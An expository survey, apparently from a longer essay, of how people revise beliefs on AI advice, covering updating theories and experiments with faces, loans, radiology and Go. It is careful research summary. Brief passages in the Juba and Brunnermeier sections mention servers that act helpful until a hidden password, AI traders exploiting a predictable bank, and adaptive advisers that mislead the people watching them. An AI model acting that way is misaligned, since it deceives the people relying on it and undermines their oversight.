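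The same habit can make people give up on a good system. Dreyfuss and Raux showed parents and expectant parents real mistakes by Dewey, a chatbot that answers parenting questions and is highly accurate overall. All the answers were equally useless, but some were mistakes a person might make. If a parent asks which car seat to buy, advice about where to fit it in the car is an understandable mistake, while an answer about baby food is a strange one. The strange mistakes reduced parents' belief in the chatbot's performance by 80% more than the understandable ones did. Afterwards, 39% of those who had seen strange mistakes chose a link to the chatbot over a link to parenting articles, compared with 49% of the others. A person who confused car seats with baby food would probably give poor advice on everything, but the same mistake is much weaker evidence that a chatbot would.

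### Reaching a goal without a common language

Juba and Sudan asked what happens when the listener knows nothing about the adviser's language. They imagined Bob, who has an ordinary computer's limits, and Alice, an extraterrestrial who can solve problems far beyond him. Alice is helpful in the sense that someone who knew how to talk to her could get the answers from her, whatever had been said before. They proved that Bob can then solve any problem that a computer could solve with a reasonable amount of memory, however long the computer would take. He tries out interpretations of Alice's messages and tests the answers that each one gives.

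If Alice's language is sufficiently unfamiliar, Bob can't go beyond that class of problems. Computer scientists already knew that Bob faces the same limit when he understands Alice perfectly but doesn't trust her, and accepts only answers he can verify by questioning her.

*A Theory of Goal-Oriented Communication* (Goldreich, Juba and Sudan, 2011) extended the idea from computation to goals of any kind. A user needs a server's help to achieve a goal but doesn't know which of many possible servers she has. The paper's everyday example is a computer connected to an unknown printer. The computer can send a page in one format, check what comes out, and try another format if the page is wrong.

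Their main theorem has two conditions:

- The server must be helpful, meaning that some way of communicating with it would achieve the goal.
- The user must have what they call sensing, a test of whether she is making progress. The test must be safe, so that it sooner or later gives a negative result if she is getting nowhere. It must also be viable, so that with each possible server, some successful way of communicating keeps getting positive results.

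If both conditions hold, a single strategy works with every server in the class. The user tries each possible way of communicating in turn and drops it if the test shows that it is failing.

Goldreich and colleagues' theorem guarantees that the user achieves her goal, but not that she understands the server. They mention someone who consults a weather site to decide whether to take an umbrella. If she has learned to take one whenever a certain symbol appears, and she stays dry, it doesn't matter whether the symbol means "rain" or "bring an umbrella". The doctor likewise makes better decisions, possibly without any settled belief about what the messages mean.

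The number of failures before the user succeeds grows with the position of the right strategy in her list. Goldreich and colleagues proved that no method can do much better in general. Juba's *Compatibility among Diversity* explains why with the example of a server that ignores everyone whose first message doesn't begin with a secret string. If the string has 20 binary digits, there are over a million possibilities, and on average the user will try about half of them. She can expect fewer failures if she tries the most likely strategies first. Juba also describes faster methods for servers whose designers had similar users in mind, and for servers that respond to very simple strategies.

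The doctor learned her code much faster because a biopsy identifies the disease, not just whether she succeeded. Suppose a system that never makes mistakes uses ten symbols for ten diseases. There are 3,628,800 possible codes, but she could work out the right one after seeing nine of the symbols once each with a confirmed diagnosis. If she learned only whether the whole code was right, she might have to eliminate the codes one at a time.

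Her system makes mistakes, though. Even the right reading fails for 10% of patients, so she can't drop a reading the first time it fails. She would have to set a goal that allows for this, such as at most 15 mistakes per 100 patients, and test each reading on a large enough group. Goldreich and colleagues' framework permits goals that tolerate a small share of errors, but testing each reading takes longer.

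According to Juba, sensing is also necessary for a task with a definite end. It isn't always necessary for an endless series of tasks, but only because the theory counts a series with finitely many failures as a success. He also reports that if no helpful server can make a test falsely report success, no server can. Some helpful servers behave exactly like a deceptive one until they receive the right password, so a test that no helpful server can fool must also withstand deceptive ones.

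### Asymmetric understanding

A deeper worry is that an AI may make its decisions in terms that have no human equivalent. Brunnermeier made this argument to central bankers at their annual Jackson Hole symposium in August 2026. He notes that in most economic models, people know different things but describe the world in the same way. Two traders may disagree about whether interest rates will next rise or fall, but both know what a rise is.

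He says someone understands a matter, relative to a question, if adding correct detail to their picture of it wouldn't change the answer it gives. Understanding is asymmetric if the AI understands how people will respond, while people's best picture of the AI systematically misleads them about what it will do. Commentators were briefly in this position when they first took one of AlphaGo's moves for a mistake.

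People could lose the ability to learn from market prices. A trader can learn from a price because she has some idea of how other traders' information affects what they buy and sell. If most of the trading comes from AI systems whose rules nobody can interpret, the price still reflects information, but she can no longer work out what that information is.

Brunnermeier concludes that central banks may need simpler rules and less transparency, because AI traders could exploit a predictable bank. He presents this as an extreme scenario and thinks AI's advantages probably outweigh the risks. He leaves formally modeling and measuring asymmetric understanding to future work. Reuters' *At Jackson Hole, global central bankers glimpse dystopian AI future* (2026) reports that Boston Fed president Susan Collins said papers setting out such stark alternatives can help discussion, but that she and other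 central bankers there were more concerned with nearer-term effects.

In *Discussion of Brunnermeier's "Artificial Intelligence and the Brave New World in Finance"*, the economist Raghuram Rajan doubts that AI differs so much from people. He asks whether humans are any easier to explain or better aligned with other people's goals, and whether the contest would be between humans and AI or between humans with AI on both sides. Finance already has ways of dealing with people whose reasons are hard to understand, such as collateral, and with people whose aims differ, such as supervision and making them share the losses. Good collateral protects a lender's decision even if she doesn't understand the borrower, but it doesn't help her predict whether the borrower will repay.

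Rajan accepts that AI may operate in ways nobody has yet thought of, and suggests this may be the real concern. He also notes that research may make AI models easier to interpret. This is consistent with Brunnermeier's own account, in which the asymmetry over AlphaGo's move disappeared once people worked out the reasoning behind it.

### What missing concepts prevent

People who lack an AI's concepts may still be able to learn from its advice, even though it can't fully explain its reasons to them. Suppose a system labels patients "A" or "B" according to a pattern in their blood that medicine has no name for. The doctor can't understand the pattern, but she knows what recovery is, so she can count how many patients with each label recover on a certain drug. If 80% of A patients recover and only 30% of B patients do, the label changes both her belief about a patient's chances and her decision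 about whether to prescribe the drug.

She would be worse off if the message were about a state she had no concept of. She couldn't assign that state a prior or check later whether the message had been true. She could still benefit from a recommended treatment, as long as she could recognise a good result.

Even with A and B, she can do less with the record because she lacks the concept. Suppose a patient has been taking a new medicine. If she knew what the pattern was, she might know whether the medicine affects it. Since she doesn't, she can't tell whether this patient is like the earlier ones, so she has to collect new cases. She would also find it hard to tell the system to ignore the pattern in certain patients. Brunnermeier makes a similar point about contracts, which fail if a term in one party's vocabulary has no equivalent in the other's.

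In Brunnermeier's theory, asymmetric understanding requires that people lack the AI's concepts and also cannot get by with a rough picture based on outcomes, as they did with aspirin. He thinks the second condition holds when the AI adapts or acts strategically. Much of the danger therefore comes from an adviser that responds to the people watching it, and such an adviser can mislead even people who share all of its concepts. His examples of rogue traders include Nick Leeson, who deceived Barings in 1995 about trades that his supervisors could have understood.

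## How people revise beliefs when they do not know how advice was produced

In the last section, the doctor did not know whether "1" meant ill, but she could apply Bayes' rule because she could name two possible readings and give each a probability. Often a person understands the advice but still cannot apply the rule. She may read "more likely ill" on the screen without knowing the system's reasons or how often it would print those words for a healthy patient, so she has no likelihood to put into the rule.

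Ke, Wu and Zhao (2022), in *Learning from a Black Box*, contrast black-box advice with advice from an expert in a standard economic model. The expert's listener knows what evidence he would tend to see in each state, what he believed beforehand and how he turns his beliefs into advice, so she can work out how likely his advice would be in each state. With a black box, she knows only that it recommends what is best for her by its own assessment. Ke and colleagues add that the most instructive recommendations are often complete surprises, such as AlphaGo's move 37 against Lee Sedol. Bayes' rule may not apply to a message that the listener thought impossible.

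Economists have proposed rules that need less. They start from what the recommendation claims, and ignore how often it would appear in each state.

### Moving part of the way

Under the contraction rule of Ke and colleagues, a person reduces each recommendation to one belief that would justify it, and moves a fixed fraction of the way there:

posterior = ε × prior + (1 − ε) × suggested belief

Here ε is the weight she keeps on her prior, so 1 − ε measures her trust in the recommendation. Both ε and the suggested belief may differ between recommendations, but neither depends on her prior.

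Suppose the doctor thinks there is a 20% chance that her patient is ill, and treats at 50% or above. The system recommends treatment. Any probability from 50% to 100% would justify that, and she takes it to suggest 80%. If she keeps a weight of 0.6 on her prior, her posterior is

0.6 × 20% + 0.4 × 80% = 44%

She still doesn't treat. If a second, independent system of similar quality also recommends treatment, she applies the rule again, her estimate rises to 58%, and she treats. A third such recommendation would raise it to 67%, and further ones would bring it ever closer to 80%.

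She may also trust a recommendation more if the system picked the treatment from a longer list, because it ruled out more alternatives.

Ke and colleagues derive the rule from two postulates about how a person should learn:

- Strong confidence monotonicity: if one doctor is less confident than another that one option beats a second, she is still no more confident than the other after both hear the same recommendation. This holds for every pair of options, including those that the recommendation didn't concern.
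- Weak long-run compliance: if one independent, equally good system after another makes the same recommendation, she eventually agrees with it or comes as close as one likes to agreeing.

If there are at least three possible states and a wide enough range of options, the contraction rules are exactly the rules that satisfy both postulates. Three people's priors, drawn as the corners of a triangle, show why. Strong confidence monotonicity requires their posteriors to form a triangle of the same shape, with sides parallel to the original's. The scaling factor is the same for every triangle, so the recommendation moves all beliefs towards a single point. Long-run compliance ensures that the triangles shrink and that the point is a belief that justifies the recommendation.

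The rule can lower a person's confidence even when the system agrees with her. A colleague who starts at 90% and uses the same numbers drops to 86% on hearing that the system also recommends treatment.

### Swinging with the latest advice

Now suppose that independent, equally good systems alternate between "treat" and "don't treat". Suppose also that "don't treat" suggests 20% to the doctor, and that she again keeps a weight of 0.6 on her current belief. Her belief never settles, though one might expect her to end up thinking the two options about equally good. In the long run, her belief is 57.5% after each "treat" and 42.5% after each "don't treat", so her decision depends on which system she consulted last.

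Ke and colleagues prove that this problem is general. With at least three states and the same wide range of options, no rule can satisfy strong confidence monotonicity and also guarantee that alternating advice leads to indifference. The working paper calls this guarantee strong long-run compliance. The published version, *Learning from a black box* (Ke, Wu and Zhao, 2024), reports that the contraction rule is incompatible with "compliance with balanced recommendations", which appears to be the same idea.

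The order of advice matters from the start. If the doctor hears "treat" and then "don't treat", her estimate rises from 20% to 44%, then falls to 34%. In the opposite order, she ends at 44%. Bayes' rule would give the same answer in either order. If the advice keeps alternating, the gap between the two orders after each pair grows from about 10 percentage points towards 15.

The rule can also lead two people who start with the same belief and hear the same advice to disagree permanently. Suppose one doctor puts 70% weight on advice to treat and 30% on advice not to, while her colleague does the reverse. Both take the advice to suggest certainty. After many alternating recommendations, the first doctor's belief moves between 62% and 89%, so she always treats, while her colleague's moves between 11% and 38%, so she never does. In this example, their beliefs stay on opposite sides of 50% if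 each doctor's two weights differ by more than about 24 points. This happens even though both doctors still hear the advice they give less weight to and change their beliefs considerably in response.

Ke and colleagues find the swings realistic, since people whose restaurant apps alternate between two places don't necessarily conclude that the two are equally good. The rule is harder to defend as a guide to how people should learn, because the last of several equally good, independent systems deserves no more weight than the first. The best argument for the rule may be that the obvious alternative, following the recommendations completely, isn't clearly better. Ke and colleagues report that this alternative does not dominate the rule when the setting stays the same over time.

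### Moving no further than necessary

A person can instead change her mind only as much as the advice requires. In *Inertial Updating with General Information*, Dominiak, Kovach and Tserenjigmid (2026) treat a piece of advice as the set of beliefs it permits. Under inertial updating, a person adopts the belief in that set closest to her prior.

For the doctor, "treat" permits any probability of illness from 50% to 100%. She therefore moves from 20% to exactly 50%, while her colleague at 90% stays where he is. This assumes that she accepts the advice as true. In the weighted version, for advice that she doesn't fully trust, she mixes the new belief with her prior. With a weight of 0.6 on the prior, she moves to

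0.6 × 20% + 0.4 × 50% = 32%

A second recommendation to treat moves her belief to 39%, and further ones bring it closer to 50% without reaching it. If the systems alternated between "treat" and "don't treat", each "don't treat" would leave her belief unchanged, so it would gradually approach 50% instead of swinging.

The drawback of this stability is that a bare "treat" can never make a doctor who leans against treatment think that treating is strictly better. Ke and colleagues call such rules conservative. They show that any rule must be conservative if it handles balanced advice well and satisfies a weaker form of confidence monotonicity. The doctor can still change her mind if the advice implies more than that treating is better than not treating. Suppose the system could also have recommended a further test, which is best at middling probabilities, and immediate treatment is best only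 above two thirds. Under plain inertial updating, the recommendation to treat would then raise her probability to 67%.

The approach also covers advice that isn't a recommendation. Dominiak and colleagues imagine an AI-assisted assessment that reports that 80% of similar patients improved partially or completely. Suppose the doctor's prior is 40% for no improvement, 40% for partial and 20% for complete. A natural response is to raise the combined probability of partial and complete improvement to 80% and keep partial twice as likely as complete, which gives about 53% and 27%. They treat a response to such a report as Bayesian if it follows this pattern. This way of updating reduces to Bayes' rule when the report is certain.

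For some statements, the closest permitted belief depends on how the doctor measures distance. In the 80% case, one standard measure and another both keep the ratio of partial to complete improvement. But if she hears that complete improvement is at least twice as likely as partial, the first leaves the chance of no improvement at 40% and the second raises it to about 46%. Two people who are Bayesian in this sense can therefore start from the same prior, hear the same statement and disagree afterwards.

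### Guessing who is over 21

In *Learning from an Unknown DGP* (data-generating process), Kovach, Martin and Tserenjigmid (2026) tested both rules on people. Kovach and Tserenjigmid also helped develop inertial updating, so they had a stake in that model.

In the experiment, 377 US residents recruited online each viewed 160 photographs of faces. Half of the people pictured were over 21 and half were under, but participants didn't know the proportions. For each face, a participant used a slider to give the probability that the person was over 21. The participant then received advice from an "AI Assistant", either "More likely Over 21" or "More likely Under 21", and could revise the estimate. One randomly chosen estimate, from before or after the advice, determined the chance of a $6 bonus, under a payment rule that rewards honest probabilities. Participants ran out of time in 68 rounds, which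 left 60,252 pairs of estimates from before and after the advice.

The advice came from an image model published in 2018, which was right about 76% of the time on these faces. Kovach and colleagues told 189 participants nothing about the model. They told the other 188 its accuracy, that it was better than most humans, and that it used only the photograph.

The informed group also saw more detailed rates with each recommendation, but the paper is inconsistent about which ones. According to the main text, participants learned that the AI recommends "over" for about 83% of people over 21 and "under" for about 70% of people under 21. A screenshot in the appendix instead shows that the person is over 21 in 73% of cases when the AI recommends "over" and in 20% when it recommends "under". Only the first pair are likelihoods, which can be used directly in Bayes' rule.

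On average, people moved 7.0 percentage points towards the AI's recommendation, but in 78.6% of cases they didn't move at all. When they did change their answer, they moved about 33 points towards the AI on average.

How far they moved depended on what they had believed before:

- When the AI contradicted a strong belief, they moved a long way. People who had given at most a 10% chance of "over" went from 2.5% to 31.8% on average when the AI said "over". Those at 90% or more fell from 97.6% to 77.6% when it said "under".
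- When they were close to 50% and the AI leaned the other way, they moved only about 8 points.
- When the AI confirmed a strong belief, they hardly moved.

Kovach and colleagues estimated the prior at which confirming advice stops changing beliefs on average. It was 0.62 when the advice was "over" and 0.31 when it was "under". Beyond these points, the average change was indistinguishable from zero, although some individuals still revised their beliefs.

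The researchers summarise the pattern in four properties: people move towards the advice if they move at all; those who start higher end higher; people move more when the advice contradicts their prior more strongly; and beyond some threshold, confirming advice has no effect. The averages were consistent with all four properties, overall and in every subgroup the researchers examined, but only 44.3% of individual participants met all four. Almost all the failures were on the threshold property, which 46.7% met. The other three were easy to pass because a participant failed only if her answers significantly contradicted the property, so someone who never moved would pass all three.

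### What being told the accuracy changed

People revised their beliefs in almost the same way whether or not they were told the AI's accuracy. Both groups left their answers unchanged 78.6% of the time. The threshold after "over" was 0.59 in the informed group and 0.64 in the uninformed group, and after "under" it was about 0.3 in both. The two groups' final answers were about equally accurate.

One reason may be that the uninformed group already had a fair idea of how often the AI was right. When asked afterwards, they guessed 67% on average, and the informed group guessed 68%. Individual guesses were still off by an average of about 18 points in the uninformed group and about 14 in the informed group. Telling people the accuracy figure might matter more when they start out badly wrong about a system.

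Dominiak and colleagues take the result as support for their assumption that people respond to the content of advice without trying to work out how it was produced. They also point out that responses didn't change over the 160 rounds, but this is weak evidence because participants never found out anyone's true age and so had little chance to learn how reliable the AI was. Some evidence also counts against the assumption, since participants who thought the AI was more accurate gave its advice more weight, by about 3 percentage points for every 10 points of believed accuracy. So people seem to have some view of the AI's reliability, even if the figure on the screen doesn't change it much.

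The pattern may have little to do with AI in particular. Kovach and colleagues re-examined an experiment by other researchers, who gave people identical advice labelled as coming from a human or an AI. People revised their beliefs in much the same way whichever label they saw.

### How the models fit

Kovach and colleagues compared the two rules with a "quasi-Bayesian" model, which allows people to use Bayes' rule badly. In terms of odds, it can be written as

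posterior odds = e^α × (likelihood ratio)^β₁ × (prior odds)^β₂

The likelihood ratio is how many times more probable the recommendation is for someone over 21 than for someone under 21. If both exponents are 1 and α is 0, the model is Bayes' rule. The best fit had β₁ = 0.51 and β₂ = 0.78, so people underweighted both the AI's advice and their own prior, especially the advice. Other researchers have fitted a similar model to radiologists, who also underused AI predictions.

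The table shows how well each model predicted answers that the researchers did not use to fit it. The last row is a version of inertial updating in which "over 21" can mean more than "at least 50%", and each person can have her own cut-off.

| Model | Numbers to fit | Share of predictable variation captured | Squared error, everyone pooled | Squared error, fitted to each person |
|---|---|---|---|---|
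| Quasi-Bayesian | 3 | 42.0% | 0.0402 | 0.0256 |
| Contraction rule | 4 | 90.9% | 0.0336 | 0.0159 |
| Weighted inertial updating | 1 | 91.4% | 0.0336 | 0.0221 |
| Same, with personal cut-offs | 3 | 95.3% | 0.0330 | 0.0158 |

The quasi-Bayesian model does badly because it predicts the smallest movements near 0% and 100%, where people contradicted by the AI moved most. The contraction rule gets this right, but it also predicts that strong beliefs weaken slightly when the AI confirms them. With the fitted numbers, someone at 95% would fall to 92% on hearing "over". Weighted inertial updating avoids this and has only one number to adjust, so flexibility explains less of its good fit.

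No model describes everyone. For 38% of participants, the quasi-Bayesian model predicts their answers better than inertial updating with personal cut-offs does.

Inertial updating also describes averages better than single decisions. Its simple weighted form predicts that people will keep their answer if, and only if, they are already on the AI's side of 50%, which was true in about 62.5% of cases. They kept it in 78.6% of cases, or about 77% excluding the 32 participants who never changed their answer. So people often ignored advice that contradicted them and made large changes at other times. A rule that moves everyone part of the way each time matches the average of these responses, but not what most people did.

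### Mistake or reasonable caution?

Judged by the AI's actual accuracy, participants overreacted to its advice in some cases and underreacted in others. The AI labeled 82.5% of the people over 21 in these faces as "over", and 30% of those under 21, so an "over" label should multiply the odds that someone is over 21 by 2.75. If the AI's errors were unrelated to the participants' own, a participant who put the chance at 2.5% should have moved to about 7% after seeing that label, but such participants moved to 32%. A participant who started at 45% should have moved up 24 points, to 69%, but such participants moved up about 8.

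This comparison assumes that the first answers were sound, and many were not. The median participant's first answers had an average squared error of 0.267, which is worse than the 0.25 that a person would have scored by answering 50% every time. Many people were evidently far too sure of themselves. Someone who suspects she is overconfident has good reason to move far from a confident guess when the AI contradicts it. Kovach and colleagues mention this kind of self-doubt as a possible explanation, but their experiment can't distinguish it from others.

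Ignoring the AI is harder to justify when it agreed with the participant. The accuracy figures and the rate of agreement imply that participants were right about 80% of the time when the AI agreed with them, compared with 62% overall. A participant who was 65% confident would therefore probably have been right to become more confident. Participants had some excuse for not doing so, because the AI had looked at the same photograph and its agreement may not have been independent support.

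When participants and the AI disagreed, the AI was right about 69% of the time. Participants' accuracy rose only from 61.8% to 66.2% after the advice, but it would have reached 76.3% if they had always copied the AI. The uninformed group's caution may have been reasonable, since nobody had told them that the AI was better than they were. But the informed group had been told that it was better than most humans, and they responded the same way.

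To apply Bayes' rule, participants needed to know how often the AI is right about faces like the one on the screen, given what they had already noticed. Kovach and colleagues point out that overall accuracy rates don't show this. They suggest that people may need to know how reliable the AI is in similar cases, how far its errors overlap with their own, or which features it relied on.

### The Bayesian reply

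A Bayesian can object that people always have a likelihood. If the doctor doesn't know how often the system flags healthy patients, she can give a probability to each possible rate and average over them, as she did with the two readings of "1". On this view, she can treat an unknown process like any other uncertainty and doesn't need a new rule.

Kovach and colleagues answer that this version of Bayes' rule predicts almost nothing. If the likelihoods can differ from face to face in ways that only the participant knows, some set of likelihoods will fit any change of belief that starts and ends strictly between 0% and 100%. A move from 2.5% to 31.8% makes sense if the participant thinks the AI is 18 times as likely to say "over" about such a face when the person is over 21 as when the person is not. A move from 45% to 53% needs a ratio of only about 1.4. Dominiak and colleagues prove a similar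 "anything goes" result for advice in general. Essentially any way of revising beliefs is Bayesian under some prior over states and messages.

The one prediction that survives for a fully flexible Bayesian is that she can never change her mind about something to which she gives a probability of exactly 0% or 100%. Kovach and colleagues think their results conflict with this, because people moved a long way from extreme beliefs. Their evidence is weak, because the movements they report are for priors of up to 10% or from 90% upwards, and even a participant who sets the slider to 0% may only mean "very unlikely".

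Ke and colleagues instead start from a long-run postulate. Suppose a doctor consults many independent systems and each recommends a further test, which is the best choice when the probability of illness is between 40% and 60%. The postulate requires her belief to end up in that range or at its edge, whatever she believed at first. Bayes' rule with fixed likelihoods cannot guarantee this, because it multiplies her odds by the same factor each time, so she either becomes certain of one diagnosis or never changes her belief.

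The conflict remains even when the doctors are unsure of the likelihoods. If two doctors start at 1% and 99% but have the same views about how the recommendations arise, any series of recommendations multiplies their odds by the same factor, so it can't bring both of them into the middle. A Bayesian could reply that they shouldn't both end up there, because a doctor with strong evidence of her own has no duty to agree with the systems. The disagreement is then about whether a doctor should weigh a recommendation as evidence or adopt it as a belief.

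A theory that fits any behaviour may still be a correct standard for good reasoning, but it can't be used to identify mistakes. To call a participant's response an error, one has to say which likelihoods she could reasonably have assumed, and her own statements are one source of evidence. The uninformed participants thought, on average, that the AI was right 65% of the time when it said "over". Someone who believed this, and also assumed that half the faces were over 21 and that the AI's errors were unrelated to her own, would be justified in raising her estimate from 2.5% to about 5%, or from 45% to about 60%. Participants actually moved much further than this from 2.5%, and less far from 45%. Bayes' rule could still explain these changes, but only with a further assumption, such as that people doubted their first answers most when they had been confident and the AI contradicted them.

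## What experiments find about decisions and lasting learning

The people who judged ages from photographs saw only a label from the AI and never found out who was over 21. Other researchers have given people the AI's explanations, the true outcomes or a simpler form of the same prediction, and measured whether their decisions improved. A few have also tested people after taking the AI away. Explanations did little to improve decisions made with the AI's help, but some evidence suggests that they help people keep what they have learned.

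### Showing reasons or showing outcomes

In *Will We Trust What We Don't Understand?*, Ahn, Almaatouq and colleagues (2021) tested whether people rely on an AI more when they see its reasons or when they see how its predictions turn out. They ran the experiment twice, with 800 participants from one online panel and 711 from another. Each participant read descriptions of ten couples who had met at a speed-dating event, including how the partners had rated each other on qualities such as attractiveness and sincerity. Participants estimated the probability that each couple would want a second date, then reviewed the same couples with an AI's predictions and could revise each estimate.

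Some participants saw only the prediction. Others also saw a bar chart of the factors that influenced the model's predictions, either across all couples or for that couple. In each of these groups, some participants found out after each revision whether the couple had gone on a second date, which gave them a short record of how the predictions had turned out.

The researchers measured reliance by the "weight of advice", which is how far a person moves towards the AI's prediction as a share of the whole distance:

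weight of advice = (final estimate − first estimate) / (AI's prediction − first estimate)

Someone who starts at 40%, sees the AI's prediction of 80% and moves to 50% gives the AI a weight of 0.25. If the person takes the AI's prediction as the suggested belief, this is the weight 1 − ε in the contraction rule.

Seeing outcomes raised the weight of advice by about 0.3 standard deviations in both experiments. The bar charts raised it by 0.09 to 0.15, and only one of the four comparisons was statistically significant. The table shows how much participants' average error fell after they saw the AI's predictions.

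| | Outcomes hidden | Outcomes shown |
|---|---|---|
| Prediction only | 14.6% | 18.5% |
| Prediction and factors across all couples | 17.0% | 22.1% |
| Prediction and factors for this couple | 15.8% | 21.4% |

Most of the improvement came from having a prediction at all. Seeing outcomes reduced the error by a further 0.16 standard deviations in the first experiment and by 0.05 in the second, though the second reduction could easily be chance. The bar charts had no detectable effect on accuracy in either experiment.

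People who saw outcomes relied on the AI noticeably more but predicted only slightly better. Relying on the AI more helps only when its estimate is closer to the truth than the person's own. Participants' revisions reduced their error in 57% to 59% of cases, depending on the group, and increased it in 21% to 24%. An increase doesn't prove that the revision was a mistake, because even a sound estimate can be far off in a single case.

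Participants may have drawn the wrong lesson when following the AI made an estimate worse, since one couple's choice is weak evidence about a model's reliability. In an exploratory analysis, participants who saw outcomes gave the AI's next prediction less weight after such a case, and their next error also tended to be larger.

Ahn and colleagues presented reasons only as bar charts, which listed factors that participants could already see, so the experiments don't show that reasons are useless.

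### Too much weight or too little

Psychologists call it automation bias when people follow an automated system that is wrong, although their own judgment would have been better. The opposite error, underuse, is ignoring a system that is right. The same person can make both errors, so an average can hide them. In the speed-dating experiments, harmful revisions were less than half as common as helpful ones, and not all of them were necessarily automation bias.

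Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026), in *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, found that professional radiologists underused an AI's predictions. They varied whether the radiologists saw the predictions and whether they saw contextual information that the AI lacked. The contextual information improved the radiologists' performance, but on average the predictions did not.

The researchers attribute this to two mistakes. Radiologists gave the AI's predictions too little weight, and they treated those predictions as independent of what they already knew. The second mistake is the correlation neglect that Amin and colleagues built into their model, and this finding is evidence that experts make it in their own field. Agarwal and colleagues conclude that unless radiologists can correct these mistakes, cases should go to either a human or the AI alone, and only rarely to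 a human with the AI's help.

The AI in this work is older than the latest version of the paper suggests. The work first appeared in 2023, and one of its trials ran from January to May 2022, according to the registration by Agarwal (2023), *Human Experts and Artificial Intelligence*. A newer AI might make better predictions, but radiologists could still give those predictions too little weight.

The pattern is common outside radiology too. In *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (2024), Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone pooled the results of 106 experiments published between 2020 and 2023. On average, people with an AI's help did better than people alone, but worse than the people or the AI alone, whichever was better. The losses were mainly in tasks that required a decision. When the AI outperformed the humans, the combination tended to do worse than the AI alone. This problem would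 therefore become more common as AI improves, unless people also become better at deciding when to defer.

### A cruder message that works better

If people misuse a prediction, one can try changing its form. Dreyfuss and Hoong (2025), in *Calibrated Coarsening*, replaced an AI's risk score with a yes or no. In October and November 2024, they recruited 149 US loan specialists with an average of 12 years' experience. The specialists judged simplified versions of real applications to the lender Home Credit and earned ten cents for each correct decision to approve or deny.

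Each specialist made ten decisions in each of five conditions, in random order. One condition had no AI. In another, the specialist saw the AI's estimated probability that the applicant would repay on time. The other three showed only whether that estimate was above or below a threshold of 30%, 50% or 70%.

| What the specialist saw besides the application | Correct decisions |
|---|---|
| Whether the score was above 50% | 73.8% |
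| The full score | 69.8% |
| Whether the score was above 30% | 68.8% |
| Nothing | 67.8% |
| Whether the score was above 70% | 66.6% |

Approving everyone would have been right in 66% of cases, and following the AI in 82%. The full score was not significantly better than no AI.

An ideal user could never do worse with the full score, because anyone who sees "43%" also knows that the score is below 50%. The specialists nevertheless did better with less information. Correlation neglect is one possible reason. Suppose two in three applicants repay. A specialist reads one application and estimates an 80% chance of repayment. The AI, which has already considered everything in the application, estimates 40%. The right estimate is therefore 40%, and she should deny the loan. If she treats the two estimates as independent evidence, she arrives at 57% and approves it.

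Suppose instead she sees only that the score is below 50%, and applicants with such scores have a 30% chance on average. The same mistake then leads her to estimate 46%, so she denies the loan. The cruder message groups this applicant with worse ones, which offsets the excessive weight she gives her own view.

The cruder message can also do harm. If the AI gives an applicant 10% and the specialist gives him 90%, the full score would lower her estimate to 33%, but "below 50%" would lower it only to 66%. Whether people gain overall depends on how often each kind of case comes up, so Dreyfuss and Hoong needed an experiment to find out.

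The threshold matters because a "yes" is poor advice if it covers many loans that should be denied. In their theory, the recommended threshold is the point at which someone who had only the AI's score would switch from denying to approving, which is 50% when both kinds of error are equally bad. This threshold is close to the best choice if small changes to it hardly affect who follows the advice, and if the people who follow the advice see much the same mix of applicants as everyone else.

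Specialists approved more of the applicants above 70% than of those above 30%, so they recognised that a "yes" at the higher threshold was a stronger endorsement. This is more encouraging than the result with the photographs, where telling people the AI's accuracy barely changed their responses.

The specialists in the experiment had no useful information that the AI lacked, which favored the AI. A loan officer who has interviewed the applicant might lose more from a cruder signal. The advantage of the 50% signal over the full score also falls from 4.0 to 2.9 percentage points when the analysis accounts for some applications being harder to judge.

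When they could choose, 69 specialists asked for the full score, 45 for a yes-or-no signal and 35 for no AI. About half of those who had done best with a yes-or-no signal still asked for the full score. They may have been right to, because ten decisions in each condition are too few to show which condition suits a particular person.

### Move 37 and the professionals who studied it

In March 2016, Google DeepMind's program AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's best players of the board game Go. Its 37th move in the second game, which it won, became a famous example of a good decision that experts could not at first explain. Strong players would hardly ever place a stone there at that stage, and AlphaGo estimated the chance of a human choosing the move at about one in ten thousand.

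Anyone who wanted to learn from the move could see what it was and who won. But professional games last more than 200 moves on average, so the result showed little about how much this one contributed. It also didn't show which other positions called for a similar move. Shin, Kim and Kim (2021) note in *Human Learning from Artificial Intelligence* that players discussed what AlphaGo might have intended, but could only guess.

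On 25 October 2017, a free program called Leela Zero gave professionals access to an AI's analysis as well as its moves. For any position, it showed candidate moves, the estimated chance of winning after each, and the predicted continuation. Shin and colleagues used the gap between these two dates to ask whether professionals had learned from the AI's moves alone or only once they could see its analysis.

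One study examined 1.3 million moves that Korean Go professionals made between January 2014 and March 2020. For each position, the program Leela Zero chose a move and estimated the player's chance of winning after that move and after the professional's. The estimate was 3.5 percentage points lower on average after the professional's move.

This gap barely narrowed after AlphaGo's victory. It narrowed markedly after the release of Leela Zero, but only in about each player's first 50 moves. There was no clear improvement in moves 51 to 140.

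Players are not supposed to use AI during official matches like these, so the improvement reflects what they had learned beforehand. Some may have cheated, but the essayist Henrik Karlsson doubts that cheating is common enough to explain the trend.

South Korea's compulsory military service provided a comparison group. Players in the military had little access to AI programs, and their moves did not improve in the same way. This makes it less likely that everyone was simply getting better over time. But players in the military also could enter at most one tournament a month and had little time to study, so the comparison can't show how much of the difference was due to AI.

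Another difficulty is that Leela Zero graded the moves, so a player who copied its style would get better grades even if the moves were no stronger against human opponents. *Measuring Human Adaptation to AI in Decision Making* (2020) partly checks for this by comparing winners with losers. Across nearly a million moves, the gap between the players' moves and the AI's averaged 3.43 points for winners and 3.88 for losers. The difference is small for a single move but can add up over a match. It suggests that the grades measure something that helps people win, although part of the improvement could still be imitation.

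### Was it the reasoning?

Professionals' play improved substantially only after they had tools that showed the AI's analysis. Shin and colleagues conclude that access to the AI's reasoning explains the improvement, but Karlsson is not sure he believes this.

It is uncertain whether players improved because Leela Zero gave them reasons, since they could also ask it about any position, including those from their own defeats, as often as they liked. With AlphaGo, they had only a limited number of games to study. A player who saw only Leela Zero's preferred move in thousands of positions might also have improved. Scientific American, reporting on a later study of professional Go, links the players' better decisions to data on the AI's moves. To separate the effect of the analysis from that of unlimited access, researchers would have to give some players unlimited access to the moves alone and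 others the same access with the analysis.

Leela Zero's analysis showed how the program predicted play would continue, but not why one resulting position was better than another. Players therefore learned from a system whose inner workings they could not interpret. Unlike a bare recommendation, though, the analysis gave them the program's confidence in each option and let them see where each might lead.

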